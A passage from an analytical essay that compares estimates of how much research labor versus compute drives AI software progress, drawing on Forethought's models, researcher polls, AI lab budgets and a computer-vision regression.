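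Forethought's treatment of the historical record gives some support for ½ in particular. Forethought starts from the number of times software doubled for each doubling of researchers, then adjusts this estimate for a future in which compute stays fixed. It cuts the estimate by a quarter because the supply of compute for experiments will stop growing, and by a further 44% because researchers will no longer get ever larger hardware to search for new algorithms on. Together, these cuts divide the estimate by about 2.4. The formula for the error in labor-only models gives the same factor when α is about 0.53, if compute grows at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85.

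Forethought's two rough corrections, made without the Cobb-Douglas formula, therefore imply nearly equal weights. The match may be partly luck, because the starting estimate comes from computer vision while the growth rates are OpenAI's after November 2022. A different ratio of compute growth to staff growth would imply a different α.

Forethought also doesn't rely on α being exactly ½. Its simulations draw the product αλ from a range of 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. If λ stays at 0.6, this is equivalent to varying α from 0.25 to 1, which includes Ho and Whitfill's ⅓ and the labor-only model's 1. The range can't come from uncertainty about λ alone, because with α fixed at ½, λ would have to reach 1.2, and doubling research input would then more than double the pace of progress.

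The product αλ matters less in these simulations than in the formula for m^α, because Forethought samples the initial speed-up and the returns to research separately. The product sets only how quickly the pace of progress changes afterwards. With returns of 1.2, each doubling of software takes 3.4% less time than the one before if αλ is 0.3, 1.7% less if it is 0.15, and 6.7% less if it is 0.6.

Forethought discusses an objection to drawing the returns separately. The returns to labor with compute fixed are αλ/β, so they depend on αλ. A simulation that draws a high αλ and ordinary returns therefore implies a high β. Forethought answers that its best evidence, the ratio of output growth to input growth, is about the returns, and that β should adjust to fit that evidence.

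This answer is insufficient because compute was growing too, so the historical ratio doesn't measure αλ/β directly. The correction for this is a factor of about 2.5 at α = ½ and more than 5 at α = 0.25, while no correction is needed at α = 1. To the extent that a low αλ reflects a low α, it should come with low returns. Drawing αλ and returns independently ignores this connection, and so produces too few simulations in which both are low or both are high.

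### A share of past progress is not an exponent

There is a more basic difficulty with Forethought's justification. Labor's share of past progress depends on how much labor actually grew as well as on its exponent. Its contribution to the growth of research input is α · g_L, and compute's is (1−α) · g_C, so

labor's share = α · g_L / (α · g_L + (1−α) · g_C).

At OpenAI's growth rates of 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute, an exponent of ½ on each gives contributions of 0.425 and 0.65, so labor accounts for about 40% of the total. For labor to account for half, its exponent α must equal g_C/(g_L + g_C), which is about 0.6. An exponent of ½ gives labor half the total only when staff and compute grow at the same rate.

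The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with the slower staff growth that Whitfill and colleagues use, 1.6-fold a year (0.47 in logarithmic terms). Compute grows at 1.3 in both columns.

| α | Labor's share of growth in research input, staff growing at 0.85 | Labor's share, staff growing at 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 25% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 35% |
| 0.73 | 64% | 49% |

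An input that grows slowly needs a larger exponent to have produced the same amount of progress as one that grows quickly. A modeler who believes that labor produced half the progress would therefore choose a labor weight of about 0.6 or about 0.73, depending on whose staff figures are right.

Labor's share of growth in research input also changes with the scenario, while a Cobb-Douglas exponent is supposed to stay the same. If AI multiplies labor and compute stays fixed, labor accounts for all the growth, even at α = 0.12. If a laboratory froze hiring and kept buying chips, labor would account for none of it, even at α = 0.9. Under Cobb-Douglas, removing either input entirely reduces research output to zero, so asking how much progress would be lost without an input doesn't help either.

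Forethought may have used the word "share" loosely. It also describes α as the relative importance of cognitive labor, so a reader could take ½ as a direct guess at the exponent. That reading avoids the growth-rate problem but removes the only stated reason for choosing ½. If Forethought did mean half of past progress, the value of α consistent with OpenAI's growth rates is 0.6, and a 900-fold increase in labor raises research input 59-fold instead of 30-fold.

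*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also uses a Cobb-Douglas function, but it models technological progress across the whole economy and combines cognitive labor with physical labor and capital. It proposes estimating the exponent on cognitive labor from labor's share of the aggregate economy, which is a share of payments to inputs rather than a share of growth. Payment shares can be used to estimate the exponent if buyers respond to what each input adds, whereas a share of growth depends on how fast the inputs happened to grow.

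### What a middle value can justify

Someone with no evidence might choose α = ½ because it can't be wrong by more than ½, but the error in the result can still be large. With 900 times the labor and the same compute, α = ½ gives 30 times the research input, and the true figure could be 30 times higher or lower.

Using the middle exponent also underestimates the average outcome. If every value of α between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the median effect of full automation is a 30-fold increase, but the average is about 132-fold, because a high exponent adds much more than a low one takes away. The gap is small at ten times the labor, where the median is 3.2-fold and the average is 3.9-fold. A modeler who wants the expected effect has to calculate the outcome for each exponent and then average the outcomes.

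Several weights could pass for the neutral choice between the two inputs. Equal exponents give ½, and equal credit for past progress gives 0.6 or more. If the parallelization penalty applies only to headcount, as in Forethought's short calculation, an apparent ½ becomes 0.375 once the exponents are rescaled to add up to 1.

A hundredfold increase in labor raises research input 5.6-fold if the labor weight α is 0.375, 10-fold if it is 0.5 and 16-fold if it is 0.6. Whether progress then keeps accelerating can depend on differences this large, so a value chosen for lack of evidence can't settle that question.

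## Labor-heavy weights inferred from researchers' estimates

People who run AI experiments have some idea of how much their work depends on compute, because they wait for chips and drop ideas that would need too much compute to test. Several modelers have tried to estimate α from that experience by asking how much slower research would go with less compute.

Suppose the pace of research is proportional to L^α · C^(1−α), labor stays the same, and compute falls to 1/k of its present level. The pace then falls by a factor of k^(1−α). If a researcher expects to work s times slower, then s = k^(1−α), and so

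1 − α = ln s / ln k.

Labor gets whatever is left, provided that the two exponents sum to 1. The table shows the exponents for a tenfold cut.

| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Times slower | Compute exponent | Labor exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.67 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 33% | 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With total compute fixed, a single worker would experience automation as a cut in compute. Asking researchers about such a cut has an advantage over asking them about having 900 times as many colleagues, because many have been short of compute and none has seen such an increase in colleagues.

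### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated that researchers who work on AI capabilities would be about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of their compute, once they had adapted to having less. He therefore gave compute an exponent of 0.4 and labor 0.6. Few people could say confidently whether they would be 2.5 or 3 times slower, but an estimate of 3 would have changed the exponents to 0.48 for compute and 0.52 for labor. With those exponents, 900 times the labor would raise research input about 35-fold instead of 59-fold.

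Greenblatt attributes the figure to "some guesses and some poll questions" and doesn't say what the questions were, who answered them or how many people did. He later corrected an error in his estimate of accelerating progress, which uses these exponents, but he didn't change the exponents.

Greenblatt's 0.6 applies to labor measured by how fast the work gets done. He counts a doubling of staff as only a 1.6-fold increase in labor, which amounts to a parallelization penalty of 0.7 that applies only to headcount. The exponent on headcount is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, almost the same as compute's 0.4. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.51 for headcount and 0.49 for compute. Greenblatt's weights therefore favor labor if AI makes researchers faster, but they are nearly equal if AI only adds more researchers.

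### The AI 2027 polls

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The forecast reports an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers about how fast their overall research would progress with 10% of their current compute. The median answer was 0.6 times their current speed.

Forethought summarizes this result as 40% slower progress. If this means 60% of the current speed, the exponents are 0.22 for compute and 0.78 for labor, the highest labor exponent in the earlier tables. But Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't use the median from the AI 2027 poll. They thought the respondents' work needed less compute than frontier work, so they lowered the figure to 40% of the current speed, which gives a labor exponent of 0.6. This is 2.5 times slower than the current speed, the same as Greenblatt's figure.

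The adjustment seems to go in the right direction, and it works against the authors' own forecast of very fast progress. But its size is a guess, and it changes α more than any other step in the calculation.

The individual answers vary widely. One respondent expected to work at a fifth of the current speed and another at slightly less than half. Two gave ranges of 50% to 90% and 75% to 90%. A fifth expected no change for theoretical research and half speed for empirical research, which the authors counted as two data points. Converted individually, the answers give α values from 0.3 to 1. Excluding the answer about theoretical research, which is barely relevant to work that needs experiments, lowers the median to half speed and α to 0.70.

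The same Slack poll also covered ten times as much compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, a group that would slow to 60% of its original speed with a tenth of the compute should go 1.67 times as fast with ten times as much. The median answer was 1.18, which implies exponents of 0.07 for compute and 0.93 for labor, so no single α fits both medians.

One explanation is that compute matters more the scarcer it is, in which case its exponent would rise as AI labor grew. Another is that respondents were thinking about the near term. Researchers who lose 90% of their compute have to stop experiments at once, while those who get ten times as much need time to find good uses for it. In a larger Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median gain from ten times the compute was between 1.2 and 2 times, toward the upper end. That corresponds to a compute exponent between 0.08 and 0.30, but even less is known about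 who answered this poll.

### How 2.5 times slower became 21 times faster

Forethought cites a 21-fold speed-up in software progress from this work. Kokotajlo and Lifland began by imagining that every researcher at a company does tasks 30 times faster, which leaves each with a thirtieth as much compute per hour of subjective time. They extrapolated from the 2.5-fold slowdown for a tenfold compute cut to estimate that, with a 30-fold cut, researchers would work at 22% of the full 30-fold rate, or about 7 times as fast as today.

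The formula, 0.4 raised to the power of log₁₀ 30, actually equals 26%, which makes the speed-up 7.7. That speed-up equals 30^α with α of about 0.6, so this step is Cobb-Douglas in another form.

Next, they multiplied by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many researchers. They chose this factor by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do, such as watching experiments and stopping the uninformative ones, checking designs for bugs and confounders, and pursuing research that needs little compute. Their 90% interval for the factor runs from 1.5 to 6, and varying it alone would put the speed-up between about 10 and 42. A threefold gain from 30 times as many researchers implies an exponent of 0.32 on headcount, compared with 0.3 from Forethought's central values.

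The poll therefore supports the 7 but is irrelevant to the 3. Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted for AI researchers being as good as a company's best, and for the loss of diversity if they are all copies of one system, and reached 26. Forethought uses the intermediate figure of 21 because its scenario involves copies of ordinary staff.

AI systems don't sleep, so they might in some sense be 60 or 100 times faster than people instead of 30. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 for this reason, but Kokotajlo would not. Extending answers about a tenfold cut to a 30-fold cut seemed acceptable to both of them, but extending them to a 100-fold cut did not. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced this forecast and predicts smaller speed-ups before research is fully automated.

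### Five researchers on full automation

A modeler can also work backwards to α from researchers' estimates of the result of automation, using the interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of each of their colleagues, all thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

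The researchers' five forecasts ranged from three years of normal progress in two years to 60 years of normal progress in three. The geometric mean is a speedup of about 5x.

Some estimates of the speed-up changed with the amount of progress in question. One researcher thought three years of progress would take less than four months but ten years would take three or four years, so the speed-up fell from 10-fold to about 3-fold. Ten years of normal progress includes ten years of growth in compute, but most of the scenario's extra labor would have to work without that growth. Another researcher's estimate rose from 3-fold to between 5- and 10-fold.

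Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They disagreed about how far better thinking could overcome this constraint. Estimates of the gain from better-designed experiments ranged from 10% to 5-fold. One researcher expected a 5% gain from better allocation of people and chips among projects, while another expected a gain of between 10- and 100-fold.

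Multiplying each researcher's separate gains gives products with a geometric mean of 14, much higher than the direct answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe this gap as typical of the interviews, but the published figures are less consistent. The most optimistic researcher's four gains multiply to at least 400, compared with a direct answer of 20. For two of the others, the products are about 1.9 and 1.5, no higher than their direct answers for the longer periods. A few very large numbers account for much of the difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland also made their own list, which produced a 417-fold speed-up that they set aside as too high.

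Forethought assumes that software produced only half of recent AI progress, so it doubles both means to convert them into software speed-ups. The mean of the direct answers becomes 10 and that of the itemized answers 28. The first conversion is roughly right. Compute kept growing in the interview scenario, so it would still contribute as much progress as before, and the software speed-up would be 9 rather than 10.

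Doubling the itemized answers is harder to defend. Unless they said otherwise, the researchers were estimating how much less time the experimental part of a project would take. That estimate already covers only software research, so there is no contribution from larger training runs to remove. Without the doubling, the figure is 14, which may still be too high because a project involves more than its experiments.

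### The exponents these speed-ups imply

Forethought's short calculation gives a speed-up of 30^(α(1+λ)) for this scenario, so the implied exponent on labor is

α = ln(speed-up) / ((1+λ) · ln 30).

The next table uses λ = 0.6. The exponents are calculated from the published speed-ups and do not appear in any of the sources. The last column instead uses Forethought's main model, where the speed-up is 900^(αλ).

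| Estimate | Software speed-up | α, penalty on headcount only | α, penalty on all research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five researchers, direct answers | 10 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Five researchers, itemized answers, not doubled | 14 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 21 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Five researchers, itemized answers, doubled | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

When the penalty applies only to headcount, the direct answers imply less weight on labor than on compute. Only the two highest speed-ups imply more weight on labor, and one of them depends on the doubtful doubling while the other was calculated using a labor exponent of 0.6. Individual researchers' answers vary much more than the rows do. Direct answers of 2 and 20, doubled in the same way, imply labor exponents of 0.25 and 0.68.

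The agreement among the rows is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the estimates come from the same five people. Lifland gave feedback on the interview study, and he and Kokotajlo used its results alongside the Slack poll in their own forecast. Forethought found the interviewees through its professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland claim only that their polls are better than nothing, which is fair because hardly anyone else has asked researchers for these estimates.

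### Whether labor gets the remainder

The compute-cut method infers labor's exponent from an answer about compute by using the convention that the exponents sum to 1. This convention can greatly change the inferred exponent, although it is harmless when it only defines research input.

The Slack respondents estimated their research progress, not research input. If λ applies to all of research input, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 10^(λ(1−α)). At λ = 0.6, a 2.5-fold slowdown implies λ(1−α) = 0.4, so compute's exponent is 0.66 and labor's is 0.34. This labor exponent is almost exactly Ho and Whitfill's ⅓, although Greenblatt derived 0.6 from the same answer. Labor's exponent would be about 0.2 with a threefold slowdown and 0.63 with the unadjusted Slack median.

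A good argument for leaving λ out is that speeding up researchers and chips equally carries no penalty. If every researcher thought ten times faster and every chip ran ten times faster, the laboratory would do exactly what it does now in a tenth of the time, so progress would be ten times as fast. The exponents on thinking speed and chip speed must therefore sum to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason this way when they start from a 30-fold speed-up and then correct for the missing compute.

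This argument supports an exponent of about 0.6 on thinking speed if 2.5 is the right slowdown, but it doesn't extend to headcount. It also assumes that compute is reduced by making chips slower. A researcher who hears "10% of your compute" probably imagines fewer chips, which could still run a small experiment on time, whereas slower chips would delay every experiment. Respondents may therefore have estimated a smaller slowdown than the argument requires, which would make the inferred α too high.

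Asking researchers about their own compute creates a similar problem. A researcher whose personal budget falls by 90% can still use the results of colleagues who run large experiments. If the whole laboratory lost 90% of its compute, those results would become scarce too. Individual answers may therefore understate how much a laboratory depends on compute, which would also make α too high.

### From a tenfold cut to a 900-fold change

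In Forethought's scenario, compute per unit of labor falls 900-fold, or almost three successive tenfold cuts. The polls covered only the first tenfold cut. Cobb-Douglas assumes that each further cut slows a worker by the same factor, but people who have never worked with so little compute can't say whether it would.

If the first tenfold cut in compute per worker made each worker 2.5 times slower but each further tenfold cut made them 4 times slower, 900 times the labor with the same total compute would raise research input about 24-fold instead of 60-fold. The average labor exponent over the whole change would be 0.47, even though the respondents had correctly estimated the effect of the first cut.

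One interviewed researcher gave a reason to expect something like this, which is that some methods work only at large scale. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-3. A researcher with a tenth of the usual compute might still be able to test such a method on the smallest model where it works, but a researcher with 1/900 of the usual compute might not.

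Defenders of a high labor exponent reply that researchers would change what they work on. Greenblatt's estimate allows for this because it is for researchers who have already adapted. Several interviewees also thought that most of the work in a small experiment is writing the code, so faster coding would allow many more of them. One said that fine-tuning is limited more by talent than by compute, and that a large AI workforce could also search for better prompts and scaffolding, the software that directs a model through a task. How much this helps depends on whether such work can replace large experiments or only supplement them, and the interviewees disagreed about that.

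Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that better thinking can get far more out of the same chips. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, or about 3.25 times faster from better choice of experiments alone. If these estimates are roughly right, compute does not tightly limit what a research staff can achieve.

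However, the answer is about better researchers, while α describes the effect of more labor of the same quality. To connect the two, a modeler has to decide how many median researchers the best one is worth. At α = 0.6 and λ = 0.6, with the penalty applied only to headcount, making progress 6.25 times as fast would take about 160 times as many median researchers. Forethought thinks that a top researcher is worth "much more than 30 average human researchers", so 160 could be consistent with its view. But the eight respondents weren't asked how many median researchers the best one is worth, and a lower α would also fit the survey if the number were higher.

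## Weights implied by lab spending

An analyst can estimate α, the exponent on research labor, from how laboratories divide their budgets. This method uses choices that laboratories actually made, whereas people polled about α have to imagine a laboratory they have never worked in. If managers hire another researcher instead of renting more chips, they presumably expect more research per dollar from the researcher. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the cheapest way to do a given amount of research is to spend the fraction α of the budget on labor and the rest on compute, so labor's share of spending equals α.

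### Why the spending share equals the exponent

Let a researcher cost w a year and a unit of experiment compute cost q. A laboratory that wants research input R at the lowest cost minimizes wL + qC subject to L^α · C^(1−α) = R. At the lowest cost, the last dollar adds the same amount of research input whether it buys labor or compute. Otherwise the laboratory could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money. This is the first-order condition:

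(αR/L) / w = ((1−α)R/C) / q.

The terms in brackets are the extra research input from one more unit of labor and from one more unit of compute. R cancels, which leaves α/(wL) = (1−α)/(qC). Rearranging gives

α = wL / (wL + qC),

and the right-hand side is labor's share of research spending.

Suppose a laboratory has α = ⅓ and $90 million to spend, and a researcher and a unit of compute each cost $1 million a year. Under the rule, it would hire 30 researchers and rent 60 units of compute, for a research input of 47.6. Research input would be 45 with 45 of each, and 37.8 with 60 researchers and 30 units. The even split loses about 5.5% of research input, but an analyst who applied the rule to that budget would conclude that α is ½. A spending mistake that loses little research can therefore produce a large error in the inferred exponent.

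Prices don't appear in the result. If chip prices halved, the lab would rent twice as many chips and spend the same amount on them. An analyst needs only the total spending on research pay and on research compute, and doesn't have to measure research output.

The parallelization penalty, λ, doesn't affect the rule if it applies to R as a whole, because the cheapest way to reach a given R stays the same. If the penalty applies only to headcount, labor's share of spending measures the exponent on headcount after the penalty, rescaled so that the two exponents sum to 1, because laboratories pay for people. In that case, with λ = 0.6, a labor share of ⅓ implies an exponent of about 0.45 on thinking speed.

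The derivation makes three assumptions about the laboratory, besides assuming that it minimizes cost:

- It takes prices as given, meaning that its own hiring and renting don't move wages or chip prices. Whitfill and Wu point out that the market for AI chips is not competitive, because Nvidia holds a huge part of it. A high price doesn't break the rule by itself, since the laboratory still weighs researchers against chips at the price it pays.
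- It can adjust both inputs freely. A laboratory that can't get as many chips as it wants at the going price will spend too little on compute, and its budget will overstate α.
- The budget covers research alone. Salaries for sales staff and chips that serve customers have no place in either total.

AI companies do much more than research. Whitfill and Wu assume that a company first decides how much to train, how much to serve customers and how much research to do, and then finds the cheapest mix of labor and compute for that amount of research. Only the second decision matters for the exponent, so the company's other activities are not a problem in principle, however complicated they make the first decision. In practice, an analyst has to find the research budget inside accounts that companies drew up for other purposes. The next section examines reasons to doubt that AI laboratories satisfy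 the other two assumptions.

### Ho and Whitfill's one-third

Ho and Whitfill apply the rule to OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute's share is therefore 1,000/1,700, or 59%. Their second calculation counts only research staff, includes equity in staff pay and uses a broader definition of research and development. Compute's share is then about 75%. Their central value is the average of the two, 67%, which leaves about one-third for labor.

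The table shows how much research input would rise across that range if labor grew and compute stayed fixed.

| Compute's share of spending | Labor exponent | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.41 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

Even at the top of the range, ten times as many researchers would do less than three times as much research. Ho and Whitfill use the central value to argue that holding compute fixed would cut the returns to software research by a factor of three.

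Averaging the two figures is an odd way to reach a central estimate, because the 59% comes from the raw accounts and the 75% from an attempt to correct them. If the corrections are sound, the best estimate is 75%, which makes α ¼, and if they aren't, it is hard to see why they should count for half. The average makes sense only as a hedge by people who don't fully trust their own adjustment, and they do describe the range as a guess.

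### How the accounting moves the share

The corrections matter individually because they pull in opposite directions, and some of them are larger than the whole gap between 59% and 75%.

Salary figures exclude stock, which is a large part of pay at AI companies. When Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job postings and similar sources, they assumed that salary makes up 40% of a research employee's total compensation. If that held for everyone at OpenAI, $700 million in salaries would mean $1.75 billion in total pay. With research compute at $1 billion, labor's share of spending would rise from 41% to 64%. This correction is probably too large, because it assumes that office staff receive stock on the same terms as researchers.

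Leaving out staff who don't do research lowers labor's share again. If, for illustration, half of the $1.75 billion went to research staff, labor's share would be 47%. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also mix researchers and engineers with operations and product staff. They assumed a constant ratio between the groups, which is enough to study how the mix of inputs responds to prices but not to find the level of labor's share.

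The compute figure is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute for research and development cost about $5 billion in 2024, five times the $1 billion used in the simple calculation. The accounts spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", so the $1 billion is only one year's share of the cost. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule, which puts actual spending on research compute at $2 billion. The other $3 billion is listed as training compute, and nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI separates training from research. The numbers also come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

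Final training runs don't belong in experiment compute, but they took only about 10% of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most of the rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. They caution that the 10% is a share of spending, not computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Spending is the right measure for the cost-share rule.

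Subtracting the final runs leaves about $4.5 billion. The next table combines the three compute figures with the three pay figures. Each entry is labor's share of the total, which is the implied α.

| Research compute at OpenAI, 2024 | Salaries only ($0.7 billion) | Salaries and stock ($1.75 billion) | Half of salaries and stock ($0.875 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, as charged in the accounts | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
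| $2 billion, as spent that year | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| $4.5 billion, all except final training runs | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

One company's budget for one year supports values of α from 0.13 to 0.64. Ten times the labor would raise research input by about a third at the bottom of that range and more than fourfold at the top. Leaving out stock compensation understates the cost of labor, and counting only one year's installment on compute understates its cost. The estimates that avoid both mistakes are the most plausible, and they run from 0.16 to 0.47. Ho and Whitfill's ¼ and ⅓ both fall within that narrower range, but the accounts give no reason to prefer them to 0.2 or 0.4.

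Most of the remaining spread depends on what counts as an experiment. If the $3 billion of "training" compute was mostly used to test ideas, the bottom row is right. If it was mostly used to generate data for models or to train versions that OpenAI decided not to release, much of it was closer to a final run than to an experiment, and α is higher.

Discounts on cloud compute raise a different problem, because the rule depends on the price of an additional chip, not the average price. Suppose OpenAI had rented its $1 billion of research compute at half the market rate. If it could have rented more at that rate, $1 billion is the right figure, because managers were comparing researchers with discounted chips. If the discount covered only a fixed allotment, additional chips would have cost the full price, so all the compute should be valued at $2 billion. This raises compute's share from 59%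 to 74% with salaries unchanged.

### Other laboratories and later years

Figures for other companies have become available as AI laboratories go public. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending covers Anthropic in 2025 and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The first labor share in the table below uses the reported totals. The second counts only half of staff cost and excludes final training runs, which Denain and Wu estimate took 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For Anthropic, the second share uses OpenAI's figure of roughly 10%.

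| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Labor's share, as reported | Labor's share, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion | 41% | 28% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% | 18% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% | 18% |

Anthropic's reported labor share is almost identical to the share calculated from OpenAI's salaries and research compute, but this is a coincidence because the two figures count different things. Anthropic's figure compares spending on its whole staff with everything it spent on training its models, while OpenAI's compares salaries with research compute alone. Under the broader definition of compute, OpenAI's labor share was only 12% without stock compensation and 26% with it.

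Z.ai's reported labor share is probably too high because, according to Denain and Wu, its compute figure includes fees to outside providers but not the cost of hardware the company owns. Both Chinese companies also trail the frontier and can learn from others' published results, so their split between labor and compute may be a poor guide to research at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Epoch AI's estimates of what Anthropic spent on compute for research and for serving customers in 2025 add up to $6.8 billion. Anthropic's IPO prospectus puts its spending on compute and infrastructure that year at $7.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. If the extra $0.5 billion all went to research, labor's share would fall from 41% to 39%. The estimated split between labor and compute is therefore fairly secure for Anthropic, but it is less clear how much of the labor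 spending went to researchers.

Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For labor's share to stay at 41%, staff would have had to cost about $4.2 billion in those six months, compared with $2.9 billion in all of 2025.

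Part of that $5.93 billion counts as labor, however, because "internal use" can include research work done by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Whitfill and Wu could ignore this because their data end in 2024 and they assume that AI systems did no research labor before 2025, though they regard 2024 as a borderline case. For later years, analysts have to count some compute spending as labor. If a tenth of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 ran AI systems that did research work, labor's share was 47% instead of 41%. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among training, research and serving, so outsiders can't make this correction with any confidence.

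OpenAI's later figures cover compute but not research pay. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Research pay would have had to grow by 80% in that year for the labor share to stay the same. In introducing its data on chip users, Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total includes compute for serving customers, so it can't be used in the formula.

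### Estimating the exponents from published models

Spending shares reflect what managers think labor and compute contribute. Researchers can also estimate these contributions directly by comparing projects that used different amounts of labor and compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) did this for computer vision without using budgets, three years before Ho and Whitfill's calculation.

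They collected 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021. The models had been tested on one of two standard benchmarks, ImageNet, where a system has to identify what an image shows, or MS COCO, where it has to find the objects in a picture. For each model they needed measures of progress, compute and labor.

Progress was the model's improvement over the baseline systems used in papers of the time. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the measure added the logarithm of the proportional gain in accuracy to the logarithm of the proportional cut in errors. Going from 98% to 99% then counts as a large advance, because it halves the error rate. Compute was the amount used to train the published model.

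Labor was harder to measure, because a count of authors doesn't reflect how good they are. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the prestige of the journal or conference that published it. The network's only input was information about the authors and their records, which it compressed into a single number before making its predictions. Besiroglu and colleagues used that number as their measure of each team's "human capital". On papers outside the training set, it explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, about four to five times as much as common measures such as the authors' past citations.

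They then regressed the logarithm of progress on the logarithms of compute and human capital, comparing models from the same year so that every team had the same stock of ideas to build on. The coefficients are Cobb-Douglas exponents, and labor's weight is the human capital coefficient divided by the sum of the two coefficients.

| Data | Compute exponent | Human capital exponent | Labor's weight |
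|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (96 models) | 0.111 to 0.140 | 0.246 to 0.350 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Object detection (40 models) | 0.246 to 0.253 | 0.319 to 0.352 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Both tasks together | 0.145 to 0.176 | 0.278 to 0.298 | 0.63 to 0.66 |

The ranges cover regressions with and without a time trend. In the pooled data, labor gets nearly two-thirds of the weight and compute a little over one-third, almost the reverse of Ho and Whitfill's result. Ten times the labor would multiply research input by 4.2 to 4.6, compared with 2.2 at α = ⅓.

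Besiroglu and colleagues presented their result as evidence that deep learning depends unusually heavily on capital. They compared it with American academic science, where equipment and software take only about 6% of research spending across science and engineering, and 15% in physics. They used the cost-share rule in reverse, to infer budgets from exponents, and concluded that a laboratory doing this kind of research should spend 29% to 44% of its money on compute. Based on reported totals, Anthropic spent 59% in 2025. Either Anthropic spends far too much on compute, or the exponents for vision papers don't apply to frontier language models.

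Dropping a few models at random barely changes the estimates, and grouping papers into periods of 6 or 18 months instead of a year leaves labor's pooled weight between 0.61 and 0.66. Statistical error is a bigger concern. Without a time trend, the 95% interval for the pooled human capital exponent runs from about 0.11 to 0.45. With compute's exponent held at 0.145, that interval implies a labor weight between 0.42 and 0.76. The lower end is close to the 41% in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported figures.

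The regression's measure of compute also differs from experiment compute as defined here. It includes only the final training run of each published model, not the trial runs that led to it. Besiroglu and colleagues note that if the ratio between final-run and trial-run compute varies from project to project, the error pushes the estimated compute exponent toward zero, which makes labor look more important than it is. Another error works in the other direction. Training a larger model usually improves accuracy even if the team has no new ideas, and the regression counts that gain as progress, although it isn't software progress. Some of the measured return to compute therefore comes from model scale, and the return to experiments could be smaller.

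The scale of the human capital score is also a problem because, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, human capital has no natural unit. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the exponent in a regression on logarithms, but a nonlinear change to the scale would. If a team's score grows with the square root of its research labor, so that doubling the labor raises the score by only 41%, the exponent on labor is half the exponent on the score, or 0.139 instead of 0.278. Labor's weight then drops from 0.66 to 0.49. Replacing a research staff with 900 times as much AI labor changes the amount of labor, and there is no known way to convert a score built to predict citations into that amount.

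## Why researchers' estimates and lab budgets disagree

Researchers' guesses about working with less compute mostly imply that α, the exponent on research labor, is between 0.5 and 0.8, while the more careful readings of laboratory accounts imply that it is between about 0.2 and 0.5. A reader commenting on the forum version of Whitfill and Wu's paper expressed this disagreement as a single number.

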